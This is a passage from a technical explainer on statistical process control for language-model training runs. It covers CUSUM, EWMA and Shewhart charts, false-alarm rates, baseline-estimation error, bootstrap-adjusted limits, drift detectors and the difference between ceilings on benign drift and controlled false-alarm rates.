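| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, even though it raises fewer false alarms. For shifts of three or more standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster. Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common advice to run a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM or an EWMA, though running two charts raises more false alarms. The Shewhart and CUSUM charts in the table would together have an ARL0 of about 206 if their false alarms were independent. Because both charts use the same data, the true value is between 206 and 370.

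The delays in the table assume that the shift is present from the first check, when the chart statistic is zero. Zwetsloot and colleagues consider later shifts much more informative to study, and they distrust any method supported only by its performance from the start. Veeravalli and Banerjee give a short proof that starting from zero is the worst case for a CUSUM, because its total can never be lower. The EWMA has no such floor, so it can start further from the limit it needs to reach. If Z is at +0.5 when a drop of one standard deviation begins, its expected path takes 14 checks to reach the lower limit, compared with 10 from zero. Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, documents an R package that calculates average run lengths for shifts present from the start and for later ones, so teams don't need printed tables.

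### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page justified the CUSUM by its practical performance. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that no chart with a given ARL0 has the shortest average delay for every possible change time, so proving that the CUSUM is the best possible chart requires a different definition of "best".

Lorden's answer, in 1971, was to judge a chart by its worst case. Let T be the check at which the alarm comes and ν the last healthy check. For each possible ν, and for each possible sequence of measurements up to ν, there is an average delay. Lorden's criterion is the largest of these averages:

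sup<sub>ν</sub> ess sup E<sub>ν</sub>[ (T − ν)<sup>+</sup> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>ν</sub> ]

Here E<sub>ν</sub> is the average when the change follows check ν, the plus sign means an alarm before the change counts as zero delay, and "ess sup" is the maximum over past sequences, ignoring those with probability zero. The problem is to find the chart that minimizes this quantity among all charts whose ARL0 is at least a chosen number γ.

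Lorden treated the CUSUM as a collection of simpler tests, with a new one starting at every check. Each test adds up log density ratios from its starting check and stops if the sum reaches log γ. The CUSUM with its limit at log γ raises an alarm as soon as any of these tests stops. In a healthy run, the probability that a single test ever stops is at most 1/γ, and Lorden showed that the average time to a false alarm is then at least γ checks.

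For the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the limit on the log scale is 5, so by this argument a chart that detects only drops has an ARL0 of at least e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. This bound is far below the true value of about 930, which is twice the two-sided figure of 465 because a two-sided chart can also raise false alarms for rises.

Lorden also showed that, as γ grows, the worst average delay of the CUSUM approaches (log γ)/I, and that, to a first approximation, no chart with the same ARL0 can do better. Here, I is the average log density ratio per degraded measurement. For a normal measurement whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, I equals δ²/2, so halving the drop roughly quadruples the delay.

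In 1986 Moustakides proved that the CUSUM minimises Lorden's criterion exactly rather than approximately for every γ of at least 1, if its limit gives an ARL0 equal to γ.

The theorem assumes that measurements are independent, that their distributions before and after the change are known, and that the change is abrupt and permanent. A team watching a training run cannot be certain that any of these assumptions hold. A CUSUM tuned to a drop of one standard deviation is optimal for that drop, but has no such guarantee for a smaller drop or a gradual decline. Lorden extended the method to unknown shift sizes by taking the largest total over a range of possible sizes, but this extension is optimal only in the large-γ approximation. For dependent data, Lai proved in 1998 that a version of the CUSUM is optimal in the same approximate sense, a result that *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025)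 reviews. His version still requires the correct probability of each measurement given all the earlier ones, for both healthy and degraded runs.

The choice of criterion also matters. In 1985, Pollak proposed a less pessimistic one, which averages over past sequences instead of taking the worst. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure does well on that criterion. It adds the density ratios for all possible starting points, whereas the CUSUM takes only the largest. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that the CUSUM has the shorter average delay if the change comes early, and Shiryaev–Roberts if it comes late.

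### Four things called a false-alarm rate

Both theorems use ARL0 to measure false alarms, but a team planning a training run usually wants to know how likely the chart is to interrupt a healthy run. At least four quantities are called the "false-alarm rate", and they can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same chart.

| Rate | Meaning | Shewhart chart, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Per check | Probability that one check of a healthy run raises an alarm | 0.0027 |
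| Per unit of time | 1/ARL0, the long-run frequency of false alarms if the chart restarts after each one | One in 370 checks |
| Per run | Probability that a healthy run raises at least one alarm before it ends | 0.24 for 100 checks |
| Per fleet | Probability of at least one false alarm across several healthy runs or several metrics | 0.93 for ten runs of 100 checks |

For a Shewhart chart under textbook conditions, the first two are equal. A CUSUM's false-alarm rate changes over the first checks. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a false alarm at the first check would require a measurement 5.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the rate starts near zero and rises to a steady level of about 1/ARL0.

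The false-alarm rate per unit of time also depends on how often the team checks. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe a study of mosquito counts that set the average time between false signals to 10 years for yearly data and 120 months for monthly data. The rate is the same in calendar time, but ARL0 is 10 checks for the yearly data and 120 for the monthly data. In training, time is naturally measured in steps. Tran and Dang evaluated their model every 250 steps, or 75 times over the run. Under textbook conditions, a chart with an ARL0 of 465 checks would have raised a false alarm in about 15% of such runs. Checking every 50 steps would mean 377 checks and, by the same formula, a false alarm in 56% of runs. Stronger correlation between the more frequent checks would change that figure, but a limit copied from one checking schedule to another clearly does not keep the same false-alarm rate per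 run.

### From checks to runs

If each of n independent checks has a false-alarm probability p, the probability of at least one false alarm in the run is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With a three-sigma limit, each check has a false-alarm probability of p = 0.0027. The probability of at least one false alarm is 0.24 over 100 checks and 0.93 over 1,000, and it approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

For a CUSUM or an EWMA, the checks are not independent even when the measurements are, because each value of the chart statistic contains the previous one. The usual approximation treats the number of checks before a false alarm as geometric with mean ARL0, which means using p = 1/ARL0 in the formula. With ARL0 = 465 and 200 checks, the per-run rate is

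1 − (1 − 1/465)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.35

A chart that raises a false alarm once every 465 checks on average interrupts about a third of healthy runs with less than half that many checks. The average is misleading because the number of checks before the first false alarm has a long-tailed distribution. Half of first false alarms come within about 322 checks, and 10% within the first 50.

The approximation is well founded. A CUSUM on independent data starts afresh after each reset to zero, so its history is a series of independent cycles, each with the same small chance of crossing the limit. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) uses this argument to show that the number of cycles before a false alarm follows a geometric distribution. In *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, Pollak and Tartakovsky prove that as the limit rises,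 the time to a false alarm approaches an exponential distribution, the continuous counterpart of the geometric. Because an exponential distribution is fully determined by its mean, they conclude that ARL0 then completely describes the false-alarm risk.

Without that result, ARL0 guarantees very little about a single run. A chart that raises a false alarm at the first check in half of all healthy runs, and at check 929 in the other half, has an ARL0 of 465. Correlation or a badly fitting baseline can produce a milder version of this problem, in which some healthy runs cross the limit early and others never do. *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions* (2025) proves that even when measurements are independent, limits calculated from a finite baseline make false alarms at different checks depend on each other, so the run length is no longer exactly geometric.

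The conversion also works in reverse. To keep the per-run rate at 5% over 200 checks, the chart needs

ARL0 = 1 / (1 − 0.95<sup>1/200</sup>) ≈ 3,900

As a rule of thumb, keeping the chance of a false alarm during a run to 5% requires an ARL0 of about 19.5 times the number of checks in the run. Zwetsloot and colleagues find that most research evaluates charts at an ARL0 of 200 or 370, and recommend choosing the value based on the consequences of false and missed alarms in the application. In a run of 200 checks, an ARL0 of 370 gives about a 42% chance of at least one false alarm.

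A stricter limit delays the detection of small drops far more on a Shewhart chart than on a CUSUM chart. Under textbook conditions, a standard approximation puts the CUSUM limit for an ARL0 of 3,900 at about h = 7.1 instead of 5, which raises the average delay for a drop of one standard deviation from 10.4 checks to about 14.5. Multiplying ARL0 by eight adds only about four checks because, as in Lorden's result, the delay grows with the logarithm of ARL0. A Shewhart chart needs limits at 3.66 standard deviations for the same ARL0, which raises its average delay for the same drop from 44 checks to about 250, longer than the run. At a 5% per-run false-alarm rate, a Shewhart chart can therefore detect large drops in a run of this length but will usually miss small lasting ones.

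Lorden's criterion measures the average detection delay with no deadline, but an alarm after training has ended saves no computing time. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) raises the same objection for changes of limited duration, where detecting the change too late can be as bad as missing it. A team monitoring a training run would do better to fix the false-alarm rate per run and compare charts by their probability of detecting a given degradation within a given number of checks. It could set the limit by counting the share of simulated or completed runs that cross it at any point, which avoids the geometric approximation. There are also "anytime-valid" tests, which bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the run.

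### From one run to many runs and metrics

A 5% per-run rate may still be too high for a team that trains many models. If 20 healthy runs each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 0.64. The expected number of false alarms is one, whether or not the runs are independent, but dependence changes how the alarms cluster. For instance, if all 20 runs use the same faulty scoring script, it could set off many alarms at once.

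Keeping the chance of any false alarm among the 20 runs to 5% requires a per-run rate of about 0.26%. With 200 checks per run, that means an ARL0 of about 78,000. The CUSUM limit rises to about 10, and the average delay in detecting a drop of one standard deviation increases to about 20 checks, roughly twice that of the default design. These numbers depend on the extreme tail of the normal distribution, where real measurements are least likely to follow it, so the ARL0 of 78,000 is unreliable in practice.

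The same arithmetic applies to several metrics on one run. Suppose a team charts ten metrics, each with an ARL0 of 465, over 200 checks. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.99. If they all carry the same information, it is 0.35, as for a single metric. For loss, entropy and held-out scores from the same model, the chance is probably in between.

The Bonferroni correction limits the total false-alarm probability across several charts, even when the dependence between their metrics is unknown. It divides the permitted probability by the number of charts, so for ten metrics and a total of 5% per run, each chart gets a rate of 0.5%. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their probabilities. When the metrics are strongly related, the correction is stricter than necessary and delays detection.

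None of these rates gives the share of alarms that are false, which a person responding to an alarm wants to know. Suppose 5 of 100 runs degrade, and a chart with a 5% per-run false-alarm rate detects 4 of them. The 95 healthy runs produce 4.75 false alarms on average, so more than half of the alarms are false. If 50 of the 100 runs degraded and the chart detected the same proportion of them, only about 6% of the alarms would be false.

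### Drift detectors checked every day

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms from repeated checks by drift detectors, which compare the data reaching a deployed model with reference data. The experiment did not involve model training, but monitoring a training run raises the same problem because it also repeats a test many times. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring with one check a day, using a census dataset of about 30,000 people and 14 features. In the no-drift condition, each day's batch was a random sample from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated the simulation with five random seeds for each of ten batch sizes.

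There were five detectors:

- The population stability index (PSI) compares histograms.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares cumulative distributions.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) use kernel functions to compare distributions over many features at once.
- Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new data from reference data, and raises an alarm if it succeeds too often.

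The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30.

| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The PSI result comes from a limit that does not account for sampling noise. Singh used the standard industry threshold of 0.2 for every batch size. With ten histogram bins and a batch of 50, random sampling alone gives an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18, for a single feature. If any of the 14 features can trigger the alarm, one would expect a false alarm nearly every day. Shewhart's limits for telephone apparatus avoided this problem because they accounted for the number of pieces.

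The low counts for the other detectors are harder to interpret. The KS, LSDD and MMD tests ran at a nominal level of 0.05, so one test a day should produce an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and at least one in 79% of 30-day periods. The KS test averaged about 0.2 false alarms across the ten batch sizes, and Singh does not explain why it fell so far below the nominal rate. A detector can also raise few false alarms because it is insensitive. When Singh gradually shifted the age feature by 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the days in the drift period, while MMD raised none. For a 5-year shift, the KS test raised an alarm on 30% of the days.

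Singh also tried a Bonferroni correction for the 14 features and concluded that it substantially reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity somewhat. The published counts do not support this. For KS, LSDD and MMD, the number of false-alarm days is the same with and without the correction at every batch size. The detection results cover only the uncorrected tests, so they cannot show a loss of sensitivity either. Singh also gives 0.05/14 as 0.007, when it is about 0.0036. The corrected and uncorrected results may have come from the same threshold, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell.

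Even a correctly applied correction of this kind, dividing by 14, would hold the false-alarm probability to 5% only for each day. Over 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm could still be as high as 79%. Holding it to 5% for the whole month requires dividing by the number of days too, which gives a threshold of 0.05/(14 × 30), or about 0.00012 per test.

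## How errors in the baseline change the false-alarm rate

All the false-alarm rates so far assume that a team knows the true mean and standard deviation of a healthy measurement. In practice, the team estimates both from a finite baseline. Different baselines from the same process give different estimates and therefore different limits, so two teams that follow the same procedure can have very different false-alarm rates.

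### What a 20% error does

Suppose a team sets three-sigma limits on a Shewhart chart, but its baseline happens to give a standard deviation 20% below the true one. The limits then sit at 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 true standard deviations. If the estimate is 20% too high, they sit at 3.6. The rest follows from the normal distribution:

| Estimated standard deviation | Where the limits really are | ARL0 | Chance of a false alarm in 100 checks |
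|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 2.4 | 61 | 0.81 |
| Correct | 3.0 | 370 | 0.24 |
| 20% too high | 3.6 | about 3,100 | 0.03 |

Errors of this size are common with short baselines. For baselines of ten independent, normally distributed values, like the invented arithmetic scores, the estimated standard deviation is at least 20% too low in about 24% of cases and at least 20% too high in about 16%. The team can't determine from the ten scores alone whether its own estimate is too low, too high or close to the true value.

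The baseline mean has an error too. For ten values, its typical size is σ/√10, or about 0.32 standard deviations. An error of that size reduces ARL0 from 370 to about 240 on a Shewhart chart. On the two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, ARL0 falls from 465 to just over 90, because the CUSUM adds the same error to its running total at every check. In *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance*, Does, Goedhart and Woodall (2020) review comparisons of the standard charts and also report that errors in the mean hurt CUSUM and EWMA charts much more than Shewhart charts, especially when the chart is tuned to small shifts. A small error in the baseline mean looks exactly like a small shift in the process. They expect a CUSUM with a larger k, aimed only at changes big enough to matter, to suffer less, but say this still needs study.

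### Average and conditional performance

A chart whose limits are estimated from a baseline has two kinds of ARL0. The conditional ARL0 is the average number of checks before a false alarm for one particular baseline, so the limits are fixed and only the future measurements vary. The average (or unconditional) ARL0 also averages over all the baselines the team might have collected.

The average ARL0 can be well above the target while many teams get too many false alarms. If half of all teams had limits at 2.4 standard deviations and half at 3.6, their ARL0s of 61 and about 3,100 would average about 1,600, more than four times the target of 370. Lowering the average to 370 would require reducing every team's multiplier from 3 to about 2.66, which would cut the ARL0 of the teams with the tighter limits from 61 to 30.

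Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated a CUSUM with an estimated mean and adjusted its limit until the ARL0, averaged over baselines, was exactly 100. Because a few baselines with very large ARL0s dominate that average, the adjustment slightly lowered the limit instead of raising it, so more charts had a short ARL0.

A team with one baseline uses one set of limits for the whole run, and perhaps for several runs. If those limits are at 2.4, the false-alarm rate is high in every run that uses them, even if other teams have better baselines. Goedhart, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *Shewhart control charts for dispersion adjusted for parameter estimation*, call these differences between teams practitioner-to-practitioner variation, and point out that an average over baselines hides them.

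Conditioning on the baseline also simplifies the arithmetic. Once the limits are fixed, a Shewhart chart of independent measurements has the same false-alarm probability p at every check, so the per-run formula 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> is exact again, although the team does not know p.

### How large a baseline would have to be

Faraz, Woodall and Heuchenne (2015), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of the S2 Control Chart with Estimated Parameters*, simulated a chart that monitors variance and found that no realistic amount of baseline (Phase I) data gives confidence that the conditional ARL0 will be near its target.

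Work on other charts reached similar conclusions. The standard advice, as Does and colleagues describe it, is a baseline of 20 to 40 groups of about five measurements. In 1993 Quesenberry raised this to about 300 values for charts of single measurements, based on average performance. Later studies of standard deviation charts conditioned on the baseline instead, and often found that several thousand values were needed. Jardim's *Xbar Chart with Estimated Parameters* (2018) derives the exact distribution of the conditional ARL0 for the Shewhart chart of a mean, and finds that the baseline may need up to 3,000 samples.

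The baseline size needed depends heavily on what the team requires. In *Guaranteed in-control performance of the EWMA chart for monitoring the mean*, Diko, Chakraborti and Does (2019) calculated it for a target ARL0 of 200 and compared their results with an earlier recommendation by Jones and colleagues, which was based on average performance. The table gives baseline sizes in groups of five measurements.

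| Requirement | Shewhart | EWMA, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable performance on average over baselines | 100 | 400 |
| Conditional ARL0 of at least 160, with 90% probability | 370 | 900 |
| At least 180, with 90% probability | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| At least 200, with 90% probability | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |

The problem is worse than the last row suggests. However large the baseline, the estimated standard deviation is below the true one about half the time. When it is, the ARL0 falls short of its target, even if only slightly. With ordinary limits, therefore, no finite baseline can give a 90% chance of reaching the full target.

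For single measurements with a known mean, a similar calculation shows that about 1,600 independent baseline values would give a 90% chance that the ARL0 is no more than 20% below 370. Tran and Dang measured held-out loss about 75 times in their pretraining run, so collecting 1,600 values at that rate would take about 21 such runs.

### Widening the limits

The alternative is to keep the baseline and widen the limits until the conditional ARL0 has a stated probability, such as 90%, of reaching its target. Albers and Kallenberg proposed this approach, which statisticians call the exceedance probability criterion. For a Shewhart chart with a known mean, the calculation is short.

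Suppose healthy measurements are independent and normal with known mean μ and unknown standard deviation σ. The team estimates σ with s, which has ν degrees of freedom. Because μ is known, ν is the number of baseline values. Let L be the multiplier that would give the target ARL0 if σ were known, so L = 3 for a target of 370. Let L′ be the larger multiplier that the team will use.

1. The chart raises an alarm when a measurement is more than L′s from μ. In true standard deviations, the limit is at L′s/σ.
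2. The conditional ARL0 reaches its target if L′s/σ ≥ L, which is the same as νs²/σ² ≥ νL²/L′².
3. For normal data, νs²/σ² has a chi-square distribution with ν degrees of freedom.
4. Let χ²<sub>ν,p</sub> be the value that this distribution falls below with probability p. Setting νL²/L′² equal to it makes the condition in step 2 hold with probability 1 − p.

Solving for L′ gives

L′ = L √(ν / χ²<sub>ν,p</sub>)

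With 20 baseline values and p = 0.10, χ²<sub>20,0.10</sub> is 12.44, so L′ = 3 × √(20/12.44), or about 3.80. A chart with limits at 3.80 estimated standard deviations has an ARL0 of at least 370 for 90% of baselines.

When the mean also comes from the baseline, the limits need to be a little wider. For single measurements, Does and colleagues note that the criterion leads to a tolerance interval, a range that contains at least a given share of a population with a given confidence. A standard approximation for this interval uses ν = n − 1 and multiplies L′ by √(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of baseline values. With 50 groups of five measurements, n is 50, the number of groups, but ν is 200 because each group contributes four degrees of freedom to the pooled standard deviation. The multiplier is then 3.24, the same value Diko and colleagues obtained by simulation.

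For the ten arithmetic scores, this gives a multiplier of 4.62 and moves the lower limit from 64.5 to 61.6. The score of 63, which raised an alarm under the original limits, would no longer do so, because ten baseline scores are too few to flag 63 and still keep the 90% guarantee.

EWMA charts need their limits widened even more because they are sensitive to errors in the mean. For a target ARL0 of 500 and a baseline of 50 groups of five, Diko and colleagues raise the multiplier from 2.815 to 3.59 when λ = 0.1. For a Shewhart chart with the same target and baseline, the multiplier rises only from 3.09 to 3.34.

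### What the guarantee costs in delay

Widening the limits protects teams whose baseline estimates would have made them too narrow, but it slows detection for every team. If the estimate from 20 values is exactly right, the widened limits are at 3.80 true standard deviations and the ARL0 is about 7,000. After a permanent shift of three standard deviations, each check has a 21% chance of crossing the limit, so the mean delay is about 4.7 checks, compared with 2 for limits at three standard deviations.

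Widening the limits delays the detection of small shifts much more than large ones. The second column of the table below gives the value that the ARL0 of ordinary three-sigma limits would fall below in 10% of baselines. The delays are for widened limits when the baseline estimate is correct. The calculation assumes a known mean and p = 0.10.

| Baseline values | ARL0 at the unlucky 10% mark, L = 3 | Widened L′ | Mean delay, 3σ shift | Mean delay, 1σ shift |
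|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 4.30 | 10.4 | about 2,100 |
| 20 | 56 | 3.80 | 4.7 | 395 |
| 50 | 109 | 3.46 | 3.1 | 142 |
| 100 | 154 | 3.31 | 2.6 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 280 | 3.09 | 2.2 | 54 |
| σ known | 370 | 3.00 | 2.0 | 44 |

Widening the limits can delay detection much more for small shifts than for large ones. Published assessments often report little added delay. Gandy and Kvaløy's simulations of a CUSUM showed only a slight increase, and Faraz and colleagues describe the effect on their variance chart as modest. But Diko and colleagues object that earlier work on adjusted EWMA charts often tested only a shift of one standard deviation of the group average, where such charts do well. For an EWMA with λ = 0.1 and a baseline of 50 groups of five, widening raises the median conditional delay from 11 checks to 15 for a shift of that size, and from 66 to 198 for a shift a quarter as large.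 A slow loss of ability starts with shifts this small.

A team can also choose a weaker guarantee. In the same example, 85% of charts with ordinary limits have an ARL0 below the target of 200, and full widening reduces that to 10%. If the team instead asks for a 90% chance that the ARL0 is at least 130, about 20% of charts fall below 200, but they detect small shifts sooner than fully widened charts do. According to Does and colleagues, among charts with widened limits, the CUSUM detects lasting shifts fastest for almost all shift sizes. The EWMA is close behind, and the Shewhart chart is competitive only for very large shifts.

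### Gandy and Kvaløy's bootstrap

The formula for L′ works because the chi-square distribution describes the error in s. For a CUSUM, or for data that are not normal, there is usually no such formula. Gandy and Kvaløy estimate the error by simulation instead, using a bootstrap, which treats the baseline as if it were the true process and generates artificial baselines from it. For a 90% guarantee, the procedure is:

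1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation from the n baseline values. Find the limit c that would give the target ARL0 if these estimates were exact.
2. Generate an artificial baseline of n values, either from a normal distribution with the estimated mean and standard deviation or by drawing from the real baseline values with replacement.
3. Estimate the mean and standard deviation again from the artificial baseline. Find the limit c<sub>1</sub> that someone with only this baseline would choose.
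4. Find the limit c<sub>2</sub> that a chart using the artificial estimates would actually need to reach the target. This is possible because the simulation's "true" process is the one fitted in step 1.
5. Record log c<sub>1</sub> − log c<sub>2</sub>. A negative value means that the chosen limit was too low.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 1,000 times, and let d be the 10th percentile of the recorded differences.
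7. Monitor with the limit c × e<sup>−d</sup>.

The published algorithm asks for the 90th percentile in step 6, but Gandy and Kvaløy's definition and proof both require the 10th.

The Shewhart chart with a known mean shows why these steps work. Every baseline gives c<sub>1</sub> = 3. If the original standard deviation is s and the artificial one is s*, the required limit is c<sub>2</sub> = 3s/s*, so the recorded difference is log(s*/s). With 20 normal values, the 10th percentile of this difference is −0.237, which gives a limit of 3 × e<sup>0.237</sup> = 3.80, the same as before.

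The limits in steps 1, 3 and 4 can also be chosen to give a target per-run false-alarm rate, such as a 5% chance of any false alarm in 100 checks. This target suits a training run of known length better than ARL0 does.

Gandy and Kvaløy tested the method on a CUSUM with a target ARL0 of 100. With 50 baseline values and no adjustment, only about half of the charts reached the target, and more than a fifth had an ARL0 below 50. With the adjustment, the nominal 90% guarantee held in about 90% of simulations when the artificial baselines were drawn from a fitted normal distribution, and in about 87% when they were resampled from the data. For the per-run target, the figures were 90% and 86% respectively.

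The version that assumed a normal distribution failed when the true distribution was exponential, but redrawing the data still worked well, particularly with 500 baseline values. However, redrawing cannot produce values more extreme than those already in the baseline, and a Shewhart chart's false alarms depend on such values. Gandy and Kvaløy therefore recommend a fitted distribution for Shewhart charts with small baselines, which requires choosing the right distribution. The result also varies with the random draws, so Does and colleagues suggest running the whole bootstrap about 100 times and averaging the limits.

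### A nested bootstrap for charts on a learned model

Some charts depend on far more than a mean and a standard deviation. In *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, Wu and Apley (2026) monitor a fixed predictive model for changes in the relationship between its inputs and the outcome. For each new observation, the chart uses the score vector, which gives the direction in which the model's parameters would move to fit that observation better. These vectors average zero over the training data. If the relationship changes, their average usually moves away from zero, and an EWMA of the vectors detects this shift. The chart statistic, T², is the squared distance of that EWMA from its baseline mean, scaled by the scores' covariance.

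An earlier version by Zhang and colleagues fitted the model on one part of the data and set the limit from the rest. Wu and Apley use all the data for both purposes:

1. Fit the model to all n observations and compute the scores' mean and covariance.
2. Draw n observations with replacement and refit the model to them. About 36.8% of the original observations will be missing from the draw.
3. Compute the refitted model's scores on the missing observations, which stand in for future data.
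4. Draw many artificial sequences from these scores and calculate the EWMA along each one.
5. Shrink the EWMA values by the correction explained below, and convert them to T².
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, pool the results, and set the limit at each check to the value that a fraction α of the pooled statistics exceed.

The outer loop, which refits the model, captures uncertainty about the baseline. The inner loop captures the randomness of future data.

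The correction is necessary because the missing observations are a small sample with a sampling error of their own, which real future data would not have. After many checks, this inflates the variance of the simulated EWMA by the factor

k = [λ/(2 − λ) + 3.72/n] / [λ/(2 − λ) + 1/n]

where 3.72 is 1 + 1/0.368. With λ = 0.01 and n = 2,000, k is about 1.25. Dividing the EWMA by √k removes the excess. Without this step the limits come out too high and the chart loses sensitivity. (The paper's abstract describes the error as an underestimate of variability, but its theorem shows the opposite.)

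In a simulated linear example with n = 2,000 and α = 0.001, the false-alarm rate of Wu and Apley's method stayed close to 0.001, while the older method's exceeded 0.06. That comparison used only 50 simulated datasets, which is few for measuring such a rare event. A second example is better evidence because it used 8,000 simulations of a small neural network trained on 3,000 observations of a mechanical system. The false-alarm rate of Wu and Apley's method was again near or below 0.001 before the change, while the older method's was nearly 100 times too high in the low-noise case.

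Unlike Gandy and Kvaløy's method, this one controls the false-alarm probability at each check only on average over baselines, so a team with an unlucky baseline can still have a much higher rate. Wu and Apley thought ARL0 would take too much computation to calculate. Adding up the probabilities shows only that a run of 200 checks at α = 0.001 has at most a 20% chance of a false alarm, again on average over baselines. The method also retrains the model on each pass through the outer loop. Wu and Apley used 100 passes in the linear example, and retraining that many times is feasible for a small network but not for a large language model.

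### What the corrections assume

All these methods correct for having too little baseline data. They assume that the baseline and later healthy measurements come from the same stable process, and widening the limits gives little protection if that assumption is wrong.

Suppose the limits are set at 3.80, based on 20 values, and a healthy model's scores become 50% more variable later in the run, perhaps because the learning rate has changed. The probability that the ARL0 is at least 370 then falls from 90% to about 11%. Increasing the baseline to 1,000 values from the early, quieter period would lower this probability further, because the limits would be narrower, and almost every team would miss the target.

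The standard versions also assume independent measurements. When successive checkpoints are correlated, 20 scores contain less information than 20 independent ones, so ν is too large and the limits are too narrow. Does and colleagues found little research that combines the exceedance criterion with correlated data. For charts that keep updating their baseline, they describe a proposal by Capizzi and Masarotto to wait before adding each new measurement, so that the chart has time to raise an alarm first. A sufficiently slow decline would still enter the baseline before the chart raised an alarm.

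When the baseline comes from a single run, the 90% figure applies only to repeated samples of that run's healthy behaviour. It does not account for differences between training runs, and more checkpoints from the same run would not help to estimate them.

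## A ceiling on benign drift and a controlled false-alarm rate

Widening the limits makes up for a short baseline, but it does not help if healthy runs really do move away from their baselines. Teams often handle this movement by finding the largest movement among runs that turned out well and setting the limit at or above it. This ceiling on benign drift looks the same on a plot as a limit with a known false-alarm rate, but it establishes only that none of those runs moved past it.

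### Two claims about the same line

Take a chart statistic for which larger values are worse, such as the number of points a score has fallen below its baseline. For each run i, let M<sub>i</sub> be the statistic's largest value across its checks. A limit c raises an alarm during that run if and only if M<sub>i</sub> > c.

- A ceiling is a claim about size. It treats movements up to c as harmless, usually because c ≥ max(M<sub>1</sub>, …, M<sub>n</sub>) for n completed non-failing runs.
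- A controlled false-alarm rate is a claim about frequency. A new non-failing run has M > c with probability at most α, and the team chooses α in advance.

Suppose the largest drops in arithmetic score during four healthy runs are 2, 3, 4 and 6 points. The ceiling is then 6 points, but it is still unknown how many of the next hundred healthy runs will exceed it. Conversely, a program that ignores the model and raises an alarm at random in 5% of runs has a per-run false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, but it sets no limit on how far scores can move.

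As the panel of runs grows, an estimate of the level that 5% of healthy runs exceed becomes more stable, but a ceiling usually keeps rising because a larger panel is more likely to include extreme runs. If the runs' maxima are normally distributed, the largest of 4 is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of 100 is 2.5, and the largest of 1,000 is 3.2. If two teams had identical training processes, the one that had completed more runs would therefore usually set a higher ceiling.

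### The case for a ceiling

The main argument for ceilings is that harmless drift happens, so a test of "no change" will stop healthy runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of six language models. One of them, with 3.7 billion parameters, was 20,000 steps into the first stage of mid-training (a phase between pretraining and post-training) when its scores fell sharply. It lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training loss did not spike. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the fall.

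Slow drift can be harmless too. In the team's earlier report on a 70-billion-parameter model, *K2-V2* (2025), the gradient norm rose slowly until about the middle of pretraining and then fell. That run produced the final model, but limits frozen early in the run would probably have raised alarms for a long time.

More precise measurement makes a chart more likely to raise alarms about harmless changes. Suppose arithmetic scores typically fall from 70 to 68 in healthy runs, and the only noise comes from the choice of test questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of a score is about 1.4 points, and many single checks would miss the drop. With 100,000 questions, it is about 0.14 points, so the same real but harmless drop is about 14 standard deviations and every check detects it.

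This is a good argument against testing for "no change", but a weaker one against controlling the false-alarm rate. If a team sets its limit from completed runs that didn't fail, the M values from those runs already include any harmless drift. A limit that only 5% of such runs cross tolerates most of that drift and also has a stated false-alarm rate.

### Silent by construction

The main argument against a ceiling is that the absence of alarms on the runs used to set it proves nothing. The ceiling is the maximum over those runs, so none of them can exceed it. A report that "the alarm never fired on any healthy run" is therefore true of every ceiling set this way, even when the chart statistic is pure noise.

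Leave-one-out testing doesn't help estimate the false-alarm rate of a ceiling set at the maximum of the non-failing runs. If each run is tested against the maximum of the others and there are no ties, only the run with the largest value crosses its limit. With n runs, the test therefore always gives a rate of one in n, or 25% for four runs, whatever the data. A fixed limit has to be tested on non-failing runs that played no part in choosing it.

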